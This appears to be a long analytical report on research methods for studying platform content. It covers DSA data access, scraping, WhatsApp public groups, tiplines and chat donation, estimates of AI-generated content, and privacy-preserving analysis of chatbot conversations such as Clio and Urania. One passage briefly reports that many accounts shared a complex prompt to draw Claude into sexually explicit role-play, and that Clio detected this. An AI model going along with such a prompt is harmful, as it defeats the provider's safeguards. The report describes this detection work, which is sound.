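The data catalogues should help, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial. They also differ in what they treat as data, because neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the word, as Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier*. Annabell compared the legal texts with the catalogues and comments that companies sent to the Commission in late 2024. Meta's and Google's catalogues link to existing datasets and APIs. In their catalogues, TikTok, Amazon and Temu favour things they can count. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, offers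 the widest choice, including A/B tests and documents about moderation.

In their comments, Amazon and Booking.com argued that data should mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. If regulators accepted both views, researchers could get neither the individual records nor the internal documents that explain them. However, the delegated regulation's preamble gives internal documentation as an example of what researchers can request.

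Meta argued that companies should not have to create data, for instance by adding new logging to their apps. This is reasonable up to a point, because answering one academic's question could otherwise take engineers months. But a strict version of the rule could harm users' privacy. Suppose a researcher asks OpenAI how often its software wrongly flags signs of psychosis, and OpenAI has never measured it. If measuring it counts as creating data, the researcher would have to ask for a sample of conversations and work out the error rate from those, which would intrude much more on the people who wrote them.

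The phrase "publicly accessible" is just as open to dispute. Bekavac and Mayer propose that it should cover any post that a platform recommends to strangers, regardless of the account's size and even if the post is later removed. Their argument is strongest for posts that millions of people have seen, and weaker for a joke that a user with 60 followers deleted the next morning, after the platform had put it in a few hundred feeds. A minimum number of views would separate these cases better than a minimum number of followers, because views measure how public the post became.

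### Scraping and browser tools

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by collecting public data themselves. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) reads Article 40(12) as allowing them to scrape what platforms display in public. But Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) distinguishes researchers the law covers from those it doesn't. The second group probably includes anyone who isn't studying a systemic risk in the EU.

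Bekavac and Mayer's audit shows why independent data collection is useful. To measure what the APIs left out, they needed a record that didn't come from the companies, and they had to collect it during the campaigns, before many of the videos disappeared. But TikTok's and Meta's terms prohibit scraping and restrict combining research data with data from elsewhere, so the study conflicted with both companies' rules. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge this and argue that researchers could not otherwise check whether the companies comply with the law. Pierri and colleagues attended meetings where some companies hinted at legal action against researchers.

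The companies would rather do the analysis themselves. In the same meetings, some suggested that researchers propose hypotheses for the platforms to test. Pierri and colleagues point to a collaboration between Meta and two dozen prominent academics around the 2020 US election. Another team later found that the published research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because it didn't disclose temporary changes to the algorithm during the study. Researchers with their own record of people's feeds might have noticed the changes.

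Independent collection also has serious drawbacks. A scraper can copy the posts of millions of people who never agreed to take part in a study, and its operator isn't notified when they delete something. Companies have good reasons to block scrapers, which spammers and data brokers also use. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms could let approved researchers scrape from registered accounts or known internet addresses, to distinguish them from other scrapers. Commercial firms already scrape platforms on a large scale and often get richer data than academics are allowed to have, so a ban that mostly stops academics does little to protect privacy.

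Browser tools like the one in the audit are more limited but less intrusive, because each test account is shown only what one user would see. The results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the account. Researchers can infer little about what a retired teacher in Leipzig sees from a Swiss account that likes posts about the AfD. Volunteers could install a similar tool to record their own feeds, which would be more realistic, but people who agree to this may differ from those who refuse, and their feeds can include posts that friends meant to keep private.

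Scraping and test accounts can't show what people saw in the past. A team that hears about a covert campaign in March can't record what people saw in January, so someone has to collect data continuously without knowing what will matter. The Commission is still debating whether to recognise scraping as a legitimate way to get public data. If X keeps its promise to let eligible researchers scrape, they could repeat the St. Gallen audit there without breaking a rule against scraping.

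## Studying encrypted messaging without breaking the encryption

Researchers can't collect private WhatsApp messages through scrapers or research APIs, and Meta, which runs WhatsApp, can't read them either. The people in a chat can, so researchers need to join the chat or persuade someone in it to share messages. They can join groups whose invitation links are public, run a tipline to which users forward suspicious messages, or ask users to donate a copy of their chats. All three methods leave the encryption intact, but the people who wrote the messages may never learn that a researcher has read them.

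### Groups with public links

WhatsApp group administrators can create an invitation link and post it anywhere, and political parties, traders and football fans do this to attract members. Researchers gather these links from websites and social media, join the groups and export the chats, including text, pictures, times and senders. They can also see roughly how far a message has travelled, because WhatsApp labels messages "forwarded many times" once they have passed through a chain of at least five forwards.

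The method works on a large scale. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that followed more than 5,000 public political groups during India's 2019 general election. Other teams choose a few groups by subject. The Partnership for Information and Democracy describes a Brazilian study by Alafia Lab, which followed 35 WhatsApp groups and 22 Telegram groups aligned with the far right during the 2024 municipal election campaign. In the WhatsApp groups, 17% of shared links contained disinformation, as did 40% of those about the Supreme Court. Many of these links had a deceptive headline but an accurate article, so judging only the articles would have produced a lower percentage.

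The Samir Kassir Foundation's study of 37 Lebanese news groups found that they copied one another's reports and that some posed as established outlets such as BBC Arabic. The foundation estimated that the groups reached about three million people through mirrored channels, about fifty times as many as directly. This estimate is much less certain than the direct count, because someone who follows several of these channels could be counted more than once.

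Neither study describes a whole country's use of WhatsApp, since one team picked far-right groups and the other picked news groups. Even a perfect sample of public groups would miss most messages, because people send the majority of them directly or in small private groups (Xiao, Gorelick et al., *Synopsis*, 2025). Members of public groups may also hold back because they know strangers are reading.

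People who know that strangers can join a group may not expect one of them to copy everything into a database. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) argues that encryption strengthens the expectation of privacy, even in groups that anyone can enter. The paper surveyed 334 WhatsApp users and found them uncomfortable with the usual methods of collecting chat data. They preferred that researchers collect only metadata, remove identities, and let people see what they are about to share before anyone else does.

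Researchers who collect messages from group chats usually defend the practice by saying that anyone could have joined and that they delete names and numbers before the analysis. Some also announce themselves in the group, but members who don't open the chat that week will miss the notice, and those who see it may start to write differently. Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, used different rules for open and closed groups. For closed groups, the team asked administrators for access and had them tell members that a researcher was present. Research assistants joined open groups through their links, in some cases without telling every member. An ethics board approved both procedures, but even in the closed groups the administrator decided on access for all the members.

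The objection is stronger for small groups than for large ones. Gondwe's groups ranged from 24 members to more than 1,000. Writing to a thousand people in a party's group is close to speaking in public, but the members of a 24-person group may all be neighbours, even if the group has an open link.

### Tiplines

A tipline is an account to which users forward messages they doubt, usually hoping a fact-checker will reply. Researchers see only what users choose to send. To test how well tips reflect what is circulating, Kazemi and colleagues studied Checkpoint, a WhatsApp tipline that received 157,995 messages between March and June 2019, around the Indian election. They compared these with 668,829 text messages and 1.3 million images from public political WhatsApp groups over the same months. They matched images using software that gives each picture a digital fingerprint, which hardly changes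 when the picture is saved in another format. They compared texts using a model that scores how similar two messages are in meaning, even across languages.

Of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, 67% had also reached the tipline, although it received only about a tenth as many messages as the groups. The figure for texts was 23%. Some of the difference may come from the software, because recognising a reworded message in any of several Indian languages is harder than recognising a copied picture. Published fact checks matched only 12 of 119 popular texts, or 10%. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that fact-checkers mostly watch open platforms such as Facebook and Twitter.

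Popular images also tended to reach the tipline early. Among the 10% shared most in the public groups, about 80% appeared on the tipline first, compared with about half of all matching images. These popular images had probably circulated among friends and in small groups before reaching the large ones. But for images that appeared in both places, only 38.9% of the shares in public groups came after the first tip, so even an instant fact check would have come too late for the rest.

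The 67% figure measures only how well a tipline covers public groups, because the team had no sample of private chats to compare it with. The images that people sent in formed 23,597 clusters of similar pictures, and only 5,811 (25%) matched anything in the public groups. The rest may have come from private chats, which would make tiplines a valuable source on those chats, or from public groups that nobody was monitoring.

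Tips come only from people who doubt a message, know about the tipline and take the trouble to write. People who believe a false message have little reason to forward it to a fact-checker. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, found that other group members had corrected at most two of 275 false viral messages in groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Members who stayed silent may still have doubted the messages, since correcting a relative in a family group is awkward, and a tipline lets people voice their doubts privately. Language also affects which tips arrive. Checkpoint advertised mostly in Hindi and English, and 82% of the messages with checkable claims were in those languages.

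Tiplines intrude least on privacy of the three methods, because users choose which messages to send and nobody reads the rest of the chat. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) studied tips without access to the senders' phone numbers. However, a forwarded message can still contain a stranger's face or address. Anyone can also flood a tipline with spam or send messages meant to mislead the researchers.

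A tipline can't measure how common a kind of message is. If tips about AI-made videos double, people may be receiving twice as many such videos, or a television report may have made them suspicious.

### How one user donates chats

Data donation collects much more than a tipline does, including ordinary messages that nobody doubts. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) explains how one data donation tool works. Researchers have used the tool in India, Brazil, Indonesia and Colombia.

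Suppose an interviewer visits Ramesh, a farmer in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The interviewer explains the study and hands him a leaflet that names the researchers, describes how they remove personal details and gives a phone number for questions. If Ramesh agrees to take part, he opens the WhatsApp setting for reading messages on a computer and scans a code on the interviewer's tablet. The interviewer never handles his phone.

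The tablet shows a list of his groups. The tool has already selected those with at least four participants and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks. Ramesh can deselect any of them, but he can't add a smaller or quieter group, or a one-to-one chat. He also decides whether to share messages from the past two months, the next two months or both. The interviewer can see the group names but not the messages.

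The interviewer then presses a button to start the upload. Before the system stores any text, software replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes. The researchers later destroy the key that links the codes to people. Pictures go to the researchers' server, where other software blurs faces and number plates and deletes the originals. The exceptions are pictures that appear in at least five groups and contain no personal data, which a researcher reviews one by one. Before anyone analyses the material, trained staff check it for details the software missed, such as street signs, scars and tattoos.

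Ramesh answers a few questions about himself and some of his groups, and a few weeks later he receives a reward such as phone credit. If he agreed to share future messages, the tool disconnects from his account after two months, or earlier if he stops it from his phone.

If the researchers come across signs of a serious crime, they consult an ethics board within three days. They chose not to report every case to the authorities automatically, partly because courts in India and Brazil may be politically biased.

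### The people who did not agree

Ramesh gave his consent, but the other members of his groups did not. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) used messages from 5,953 groups, shared by 3,500 donors in Uttar Pradesh. The median group had 104 members. If every group had 104 members, the groups would have about 619,000 memberships in total, or 177 per donor, though many people would belong to several of the groups.

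Garimella and Chauchard think asking everyone for consent might be impractical, so they rely on anonymisation and the GDPR's provision for work in the public interest. They acknowledge that no anonymisation is perfect.

Xiao and colleagues consider this protection weak. Software that removes personal details looks for patterns, such as a row of digits or a common name. If someone writes that the widow opposite the temple has stopped paying rent, the software has no pattern to detect, but everyone in the village knows who she is. The staff who check the messages by hand might notice that this identifies her, but only by reading what she or her neighbours wrote.

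Xiao and colleagues built Synopsis so that journalists could count messages without reading them. A language model turns each donated message into a list of 500 numbers that represents its meaning. Software can often reconstruct a message from its list, so Synopsis keeps the lists encrypted across several servers, and no single operator can read them. A journalist enters a topic and receives the number of similar messages per day, with a random error added to hide whether any particular message is in the collection. In tests on 34,024 Hindi messages from public groups, a search took about 30 seconds, and the more precise type of search was over 94% accurate. But the journalist can't open the messages to check whether the software has grouped them sensibly.

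*Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* describes an app that processes chats on the user's phone. It gives researchers message counts and the names of linked websites, but not the messages or the full links. In a test with ten people in the United States, the researchers found that a single member posted most of the links in each chat. They could see that someone had shared a YouTube video, but not what it showed. Tools that better protect people who never agreed to take part reveal less about whether content is false or AI-made.

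### Who donates

Garimella and Chauchard first tried to recruit a random sample in one district of Uttar Pradesh in August 2023. They planned to approach 800 people but stopped after six days because the share who donated never passed 15%, despite relatively large payments. More than half of the people they contacted had no smartphone, had no internet data at the time, or barely used WhatsApp, so the rate among those who could have donated was at least twice as high. Young men were almost three times as likely to donate.

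In Brazil the team asked people only whether they would donate. In Blumenau, a fairly wealthy southern city, 25% of 426 people said they would. In the poorer state of Pernambuco, 18.3% of 999 people said they would, or 35% of those active enough in groups to qualify. Fewer would probably go through with it.

The team then switched to quotas. Many interviewers each recruited a few people near their homes, with limits on how many could come from any one demographic group. In pilots, 379 people in India donated 1,094 chat groups and 201 people in São Paulo donated 792. Quotas can make donors resemble the population in age or religion, but they can't bring in people who would never show their chats to a stranger. Chatbot logs that users volunteer have the same weakness.

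Donors shared most of the groups they were allowed to share, on average 3.94 out of 5 in Brazil and 2.86 out of 3.32 in India. Garimella and Chauchard see little evidence that people held back particular groups. But the rules had already excluded most of each donor's WhatsApp activity. The average donor belonged to 23.2 groups in Brazil and 15.85 in India, so the researchers received about a sixth of these groups. They received no one-to-one chats, though donors had an average of 171 in Brazil and 140 in India.

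The people missing from a study can matter a great deal. The Indian donors in Garimella and colleagues' three-country study were 31 Hindu men from one village in Jharkhand. Muslims make up a significant share of the village, but none took part. Of the viral messages in these men's groups, 26% contained misinformation, and 44% of that misinformation was anti-Muslim. The Indian data don't show what the village's Muslims receive.

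Liu and colleagues had a broader sample. They randomly chose ten districts of Uttar Pradesh and ten villages in each, then filled quotas for age, caste and religion, but not for gender. A professional fact-checker labelled 2,019 items that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times and found misinformation in 401 of them (about a fifth). The researchers could see when a message reached each donated group but not who had forwarded it, so they estimated its route from the timing. They concluded that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda spread to more groups and through longer chains than other messages. Because of privacy restrictions, they did not classify messages that had not gone viral.

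### How much of the content is AI-made

Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, examined by hand about 2,000 viral items from August to October 2023 and found fewer than a dozen that were recognisably made with AI, mostly images and videos. Around 400 people in rural India had donated the items from more than 1,000 chat groups. The AI-made items included pictures presented as showing a new railway station in the city of Ayodhya, and a video of a muscular monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. During the 2024 Indian election, Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content the researchers had seen was AI-generated, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

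Gondwe's study of South Africa's 2024 election gives a very different impression. It describes WhatsApp groups saturated with convincing AI-made videos and audio clips. One video showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the African National Congress won, and another showed Donald Trump endorsing the rival MK party. The team collected 22,384 messages from 47 groups, but Gondwe doesn't report how many were AI-made. The team had also picked the groups because they were politically active.

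The audience figures are also doubtful. Gondwe writes that a fake video of the rapper Eminem supporting another party reached more than 173,000 viewers, but explains in a note that this is an upper limit based on the combined membership of the groups where it circulated. A WhatsApp group can have at most 1,024 members, so that total would require at least 169 full groups, but the study followed only 47.

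Researchers have better measurements for public platforms. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates that AI made about 12% of the images but only about 1% of the texts in election posts on X. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) classified 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes. Most of these were harmless or not political, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026.

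| Source | Material | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella | About 2,000 viral WhatsApp items from rural India, 2023 | Under 0.6% |
| Gondwe | 22,384 messages from political WhatsApp groups in South Africa, 2024 | Not given |
| *Synthetic Politics* | Election posts on X | About 12% of images and 1% of texts |
| Livernoche and colleagues | Images about Canada's 2025 election on public platforms | 5.9% |
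| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Web pages, August 2026 | About a quarter contained AI text |

The low Indian figure could mean that AI content was rare or that Garimella did not recognise it. For images, rarity is the better explanation. If AI had made 12% of the viral items, there would have been about 240, and Garimella would have missed at least 95% of them. That is unlikely, because many AI images from 2023 had visible flaws. The comparison is rough, since the 12% comes from a different platform and covers only images, but a few missed images would not explain such a large difference.

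The count is of almost no use for text. Garimella found no AI-written messages, and suggests this is because AI tools were still weak in Hindi and AI text is hard to recognise. Synthetic audio can be hard to spot too, because a person who looks only for strange hands and faces would miss a false voice in a genuine video. During India's 2024 election, fact-checkers who ran a tipline for suspected deepfakes saw more videos with synthetic audio than deepfakes, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

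Counting only viral messages also misses some uses of AI. Messages marked as forwarded many times make up about 1% of those that people donated in India and Brazil. A campaign that uses AI to write a different message for each group may never produce one that gets this label, and neither will a chatbot that talks to voters one at a time. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports relatively few deepfakes but many other uses of AI in Indian and Taiwanese politics. Some Indian candidates, for example, approved AI-generated versions of themselves, which a count of only deceptive fakes would have left out.

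The Indian count is also three years old, and more recent research on messaging apps doesn't replace it. Liu and colleagues labelled messages as misinformation, hate speech or propaganda, but not as AI-made. The Partnership for Information and Democracy gives no AI figures for the Brazilian or Lebanese groups either. AI models have improved so much since 2023 that a low count of recognisable AI images today would be much weaker evidence that AI images are rare.

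Researchers could test how well their checkers recognise AI content by secretly adding items of known origin to the sample. Suppose the checkers flag a share *f* of the real sample as AI-made, catch a share *c* of the planted AI items and wrongly flag a share *w* of the planted genuine ones. The true share of AI content is then (*f* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*). For example, suppose they flag 3% of the real sample and wrongly flag 2% of the planted genuine items. The true share is then 1.7% if they catch 60% of the planted AI items, but 12.5% if they catch only 10%.

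Agreement among the people who label messages can't replace this test. Gondwe's assistants agreed closely (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but people can also agree because the same video fooled them. Correction can matter a lot. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the detection software's uncorrected estimate of AI text on web pages from before late 2022 was substantially higher than the corrected estimate.

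### What a repeated, representative sample would need

To find out whether AI content in messaging apps is increasing, researchers would have to measure it repeatedly, in the same way, in a representative sample of users. None of these studies does that. The Indian, Indonesian and Colombian donors were different kinds of people, and the samples of public groups depend on which links a team happened to find.

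The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose AI content rises from 1% to 2% of messages between two rounds, and the checkers recognise all of it. Researchers would need about 2,300 unrelated messages in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual statistical threshold. But messages from the same person's chats tend to be alike. With 50 messages per donor and a correlation of 0.1 between them, researchers would need about 13,600 messages from 273 donors in each round. If 15% of people agreed to donate, the team would have to approach about 1,800 people each time. Liu and colleagues recruited almost 13 times as many donors as the 273 needed here.

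Refusals are the harder problem. If 85% of a random sample refuses to donate messages, the true share of AI content could lie anywhere in a range 85 percentage points wide, unless researchers assume something about the people who refused. Researchers could support such an assumption by asking refusers in a short survey how many groups they belong to, whether any are political and what they forward, though some would decline that as well. Each round of donations would also need a new random sample, since people who donated once may have changed how they write.

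The sample would have to include ordinary messages, small groups and one-to-one chats, where people have the strongest claim to privacy. Processing this material on the phone or with a system like Synopsis would reduce the intrusion. But researchers couldn't look at suspicious items themselves, so they would depend entirely on detection software and have to test it with planted items in every round.

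A long study would also depend on Meta. WhatsApp Explorer uses WhatsApp's web version through connections that outside programmers worked out, and Meta could change them at any time, though Garimella and Chauchard had seen no serious disruption in two years. Money may be a bigger obstacle, as they expect the cost of interviewers, servers and payments to prevent many teams from collecting a large or representative sample even once.

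## Statistics from chatbot conversations that protect individual users

AI providers can read what their users write, unlike Meta with private WhatsApp messages. Their difficulty is publishing what millions of conversations have in common without exposing any user. Deleting names isn't enough, because other details can still identify someone. Some providers therefore use software instead of people to analyze the conversations, and publish only totals and general descriptions.

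### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to gather statistics from chatbot conversations while protecting individual users. Anthropic has used the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, for studies such as its Economic Index.

Suppose Maria asks Claude to improve a letter contesting a parking fine in Bristol. Clio handles the conversation in six steps:

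1. Claude reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details, so Maria's conversation becomes "help with writing an appeal against a parking fine". Ordinary software records simpler attributes, such as the number of messages. Anthropic calls each attribute a facet.
2. Another model turns the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software groups answers whose numbers are close together. Maria's joins a cluster of other appeals against fines.
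3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It checks both because one busy user could otherwise fill a cluster alone.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude rates each description for privacy on a scale of one to five, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.
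6. Claude arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broader headings.

Analysts see the headings, descriptions and counts, but not Maria's letter. The team estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to repeat such a study every week.

### What the tests of Clio cover

To test the sorting, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set of invented conversations, on harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's reluctance to deal with such material explains part of the drop, and some of the harmful subjects also overlapped.

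Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones. The team also had people check Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations, and the reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations that covered several subjects, where the summary left some out.

These tests show only how well Clio identifies a conversation's topic, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns people not to cite the 2024 figures for judgments about a user's mood or Claude's behaviour. The appendix also explains how Clio can exaggerate harm. If Claude is asked what went wrong in a conversation, it will always name a fault, even when there was none. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour clear accounts of harmful behaviour, so a cluster of ordinary legal questions may be titled "uncredentialed legal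 advice". Anthropic advises researchers not to use the size of such a cluster to measure how common a harm is, and instead to give Claude fixed categories to choose from, including one for "nothing notable".

For the privacy audit, the team ran an automated checker on 5,000 conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. The same was true of 1.5% of Claude's summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The checker was also a Claude model, and it had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. Because AI models both wrote and checked the descriptions, if one fails to recognise a detail as private, the other could easily miss it too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages may be linked.

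Clio has also helped Anthropic find coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed a large cluster, and Anthropic's staff concluded that someone was running automated accounts to produce spam. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Several of the schemes used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

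But for safety work Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. These cases are therefore evidence that clustering finds abuse, but not that a system can do so while protecting everyone's privacy.

### Answers with deliberate errors

Clio's protections depend on Claude following instructions, and nobody can prove that it always will. Differential privacy, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic barely depends on any one person's data. The simplest way to achieve it is randomised response, which adds random errors to people's answers.

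Suppose a company asks 10,000 users whether they have come to harm by following a chatbot's advice. Each user's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4, so a user who wasn't harmed has a 25% chance of being recorded as "yes". If a hacker steals the records and finds a "yes" beside Daniel's name, Daniel can say that his phone reversed the answer. The computer scientist Aaron Roth calls this "plausible deniability" in Popular Science's *Here's how Apple can figure out which emojis are popular*.

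The company can still estimate how many users were harmed, because it knows how often the phones reverse answers. If no users had been harmed, about 25% of the answers would be "yes". Each additional percentage point of harmed users raises that share by half a point. If 26% of the answers are "yes", the estimate is (26 − 25) ÷ 0.5, or 2% of users.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.7%. If every answer were truthful, the standard error would be 0.14 points.

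A harm that affects 0.1% of users would be too rare to detect among 10,000 users. The ten people harmed would add about five "yes" answers to the 2,500 that the reversals produce anyway, and that 2,500 typically varies by about 43 by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the usual statistical threshold, the company would need answers from about 5.9 million users.

### What ε means

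The formal definition compares two sets of data, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A method *M* that turns data into published results is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The number e^ε limits how many times more likely any result can become when one record is added or removed. If ε is 0, the result can't depend on anybody's data, so it is useless. In the example above, a "yes" is three times as likely from a user who was harmed as from one who wasn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The other term, δ, is a tiny allowance for results that break the limit, and it is zero for randomised response.

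Suppose an insurer thinks there is an even chance that Daniel came to harm. If ε is ln 3, seeing his recorded answer can make the insurer at most 75% sure. If ε is 5, the limit rises above 99%. These are worst cases, and a real system may leak much less, but a large ε does not guarantee that it will.

The guarantee holds no matter what else the insurer knows, and nothing anyone does later with the published result can weaken it. But each additional statistic published about the same people does weaken it. If a company publishes two, each with an ε of 1, the limit for the pair is 2. The guarantee also doesn't hide facts about groups. If a statistic shows that most students at a school have chatbots write their essays, a teacher may suspect a student whose data the study never included.

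The same ε can allow much more precise counts if someone trustworthy holds the true answers. The company can then count them and add a single random number to the total. With the standard method and an ε of ln 3, this typically shifts the total by about 1.3, whether the company has 10,000 users or 10 million. The ten harmed users would still show up in the total, perhaps as nine or eleven. Randomised response needs much more noise because it also protects users from the company.

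### Urania's guarantee and what it costs

Differential privacy is easier to apply to a count than to a written description of a cluster. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) presents a Google system that produces descriptions much like Clio's, but with a differential privacy guarantee.

Like Clio, Urania first uses one model to summarise each conversation and another to turn the summary into numbers. It then adds noise while calculating the centre of each cluster, so that no single conversation can move a centre much. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster, and drops any cluster whose noisy count is too low.

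To describe a cluster, a model reads a sample of its conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone. A user's name can't appear unless it is on the list, which comes from public data or from terms that many conversations share. The privacy guarantee holds even if the first model picks the wrong keywords, because the noise limits how much any one conversation can affect the result.

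Anthropic hadn't released Clio's code, so the team compared Urania with Simple-Clio, its own simplified version of Clio, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows the results for four levels of noise. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Limit on how much one conversation can multiply the chance of a result | Simple-Clio's topics that Urania also found |
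|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | About 24 million | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | About 150 | 8% |

Even at the strictest setting, an ε of 5, the insurer could in theory become almost certain about Daniel. At that setting Urania found one topic in twelve, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Much of the loss seems to come from the private clustering, which leaves some cluster centres so far from any conversation that none join them. A better clustering method might recover some of the lost topics.

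Liu, Cohen and colleagues also had an AI model choose which system's description better fitted a conversation, and it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Their examples, however, suggest that Urania's privacy protections make its descriptions worse. For a conversation in which someone asked a chatbot whether it spoke Russian, Simple-Clio's cluster description was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When an AI model scored each description on its own from one to five, both systems averaged below 1.4. The preference for Urania's descriptions is therefore weak evidence that either system's would help a researcher, and the team recommends that people judge them in future.

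The team also tested how well an attacker could tell whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe this as evidence of "significantly stronger protection". But the test had only 200 runs, so few that chance could move each score by about 0.04. The team also hadn't designed its conversations to be hard to protect, so the proof is a better reason to trust Urania than this test.

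The proof, however, only guarantees privacy for each conversation separately. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a user with several conversations can affect both the clustering and the statistics for several clusters. If someone has discussed an illness in 20 conversations, the limit on privacy loss for all of them together is 20 times ε. An ε of 5 becomes 100, which gives practically no protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. This protection matters most for people who depend heavily on a chatbot, since they have the most conversations and often the most to keep private.

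### Which rare harms disappear

Privacy protection limits how much a few people can change a result, so it can conflict with detecting rare harms. The conflict depends on the number of people affected, not their share of users, and on how much researchers want to know about them.

The 0.07% rate that OpenAI gives for possible signs of psychosis or mania amounts to about 630,000 ChatGPT users a week. A provider could add enough noise to protect each of them and the published total would barely change, so a provider that can already count such cases can't reasonably cite privacy as a reason to withhold the total. Even randomised response could detect a harm that common with answers from about 12 million users, but detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would take about 1.2 billion users in each round.

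Detailed statistics are harder to publish safely. A pattern in 0.07% of conversations would appear about 175 times in a sample of 250,000. If the minimum cluster size were 50, the pattern could be published as one cluster, but if it were split evenly between ten countries, every country's cluster would be too small. Asking more questions also makes each answer less accurate. If 100 questions about the same users share an ε of ln 3, the noise in each answer is typically about 130 people, compared with 1.3 for a single question.

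These statistics are most likely to miss new kinds of harm, because a provider can count cases only after someone has thought to look for them. Clio's main attraction is its ability to reveal patterns nobody expected, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it needs many similar conversations to do so and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The first few people whom a chatbot harms in a new way will probably describe the experience differently from one another, so their conversations may be scattered among clusters about religion, physics or relationships. Reports from families and doctors will still be the most likely way to discover such cases.

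Very small percentages are also imprecise because they can rest on only a few conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01% of American ones asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. Even if all 250,000 were American, 0.002% would be five conversations. Chance or a few classification errors could easily have made it two or ten. The figure is evidence that such conversations are rare on Claude, but it can't show whether they are becoming more common.

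### Protected hardware, users' devices and outside questions

Urania limits what a published statistic reveals, but the company that runs it still holds the conversations. Google has tested a way to analyse text without being able to read it, using a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running.

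*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports a trial with users of Recorder, a transcription app on Google's Pixel phones, who had agreed to help improve the app. Each phone encrypts a transcript before sending it, and a key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the key only to programs on a public list. One of these programs, a small AI model, sorts the transcript into a category such as "business meeting" or "reminder". Another counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise to the totals, with an ε of 1. Google receives only the noisy totals. Google had already used the same approach to find new words in its Gboard keyboard. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that outsiders could discover any breach of the privacy rules.

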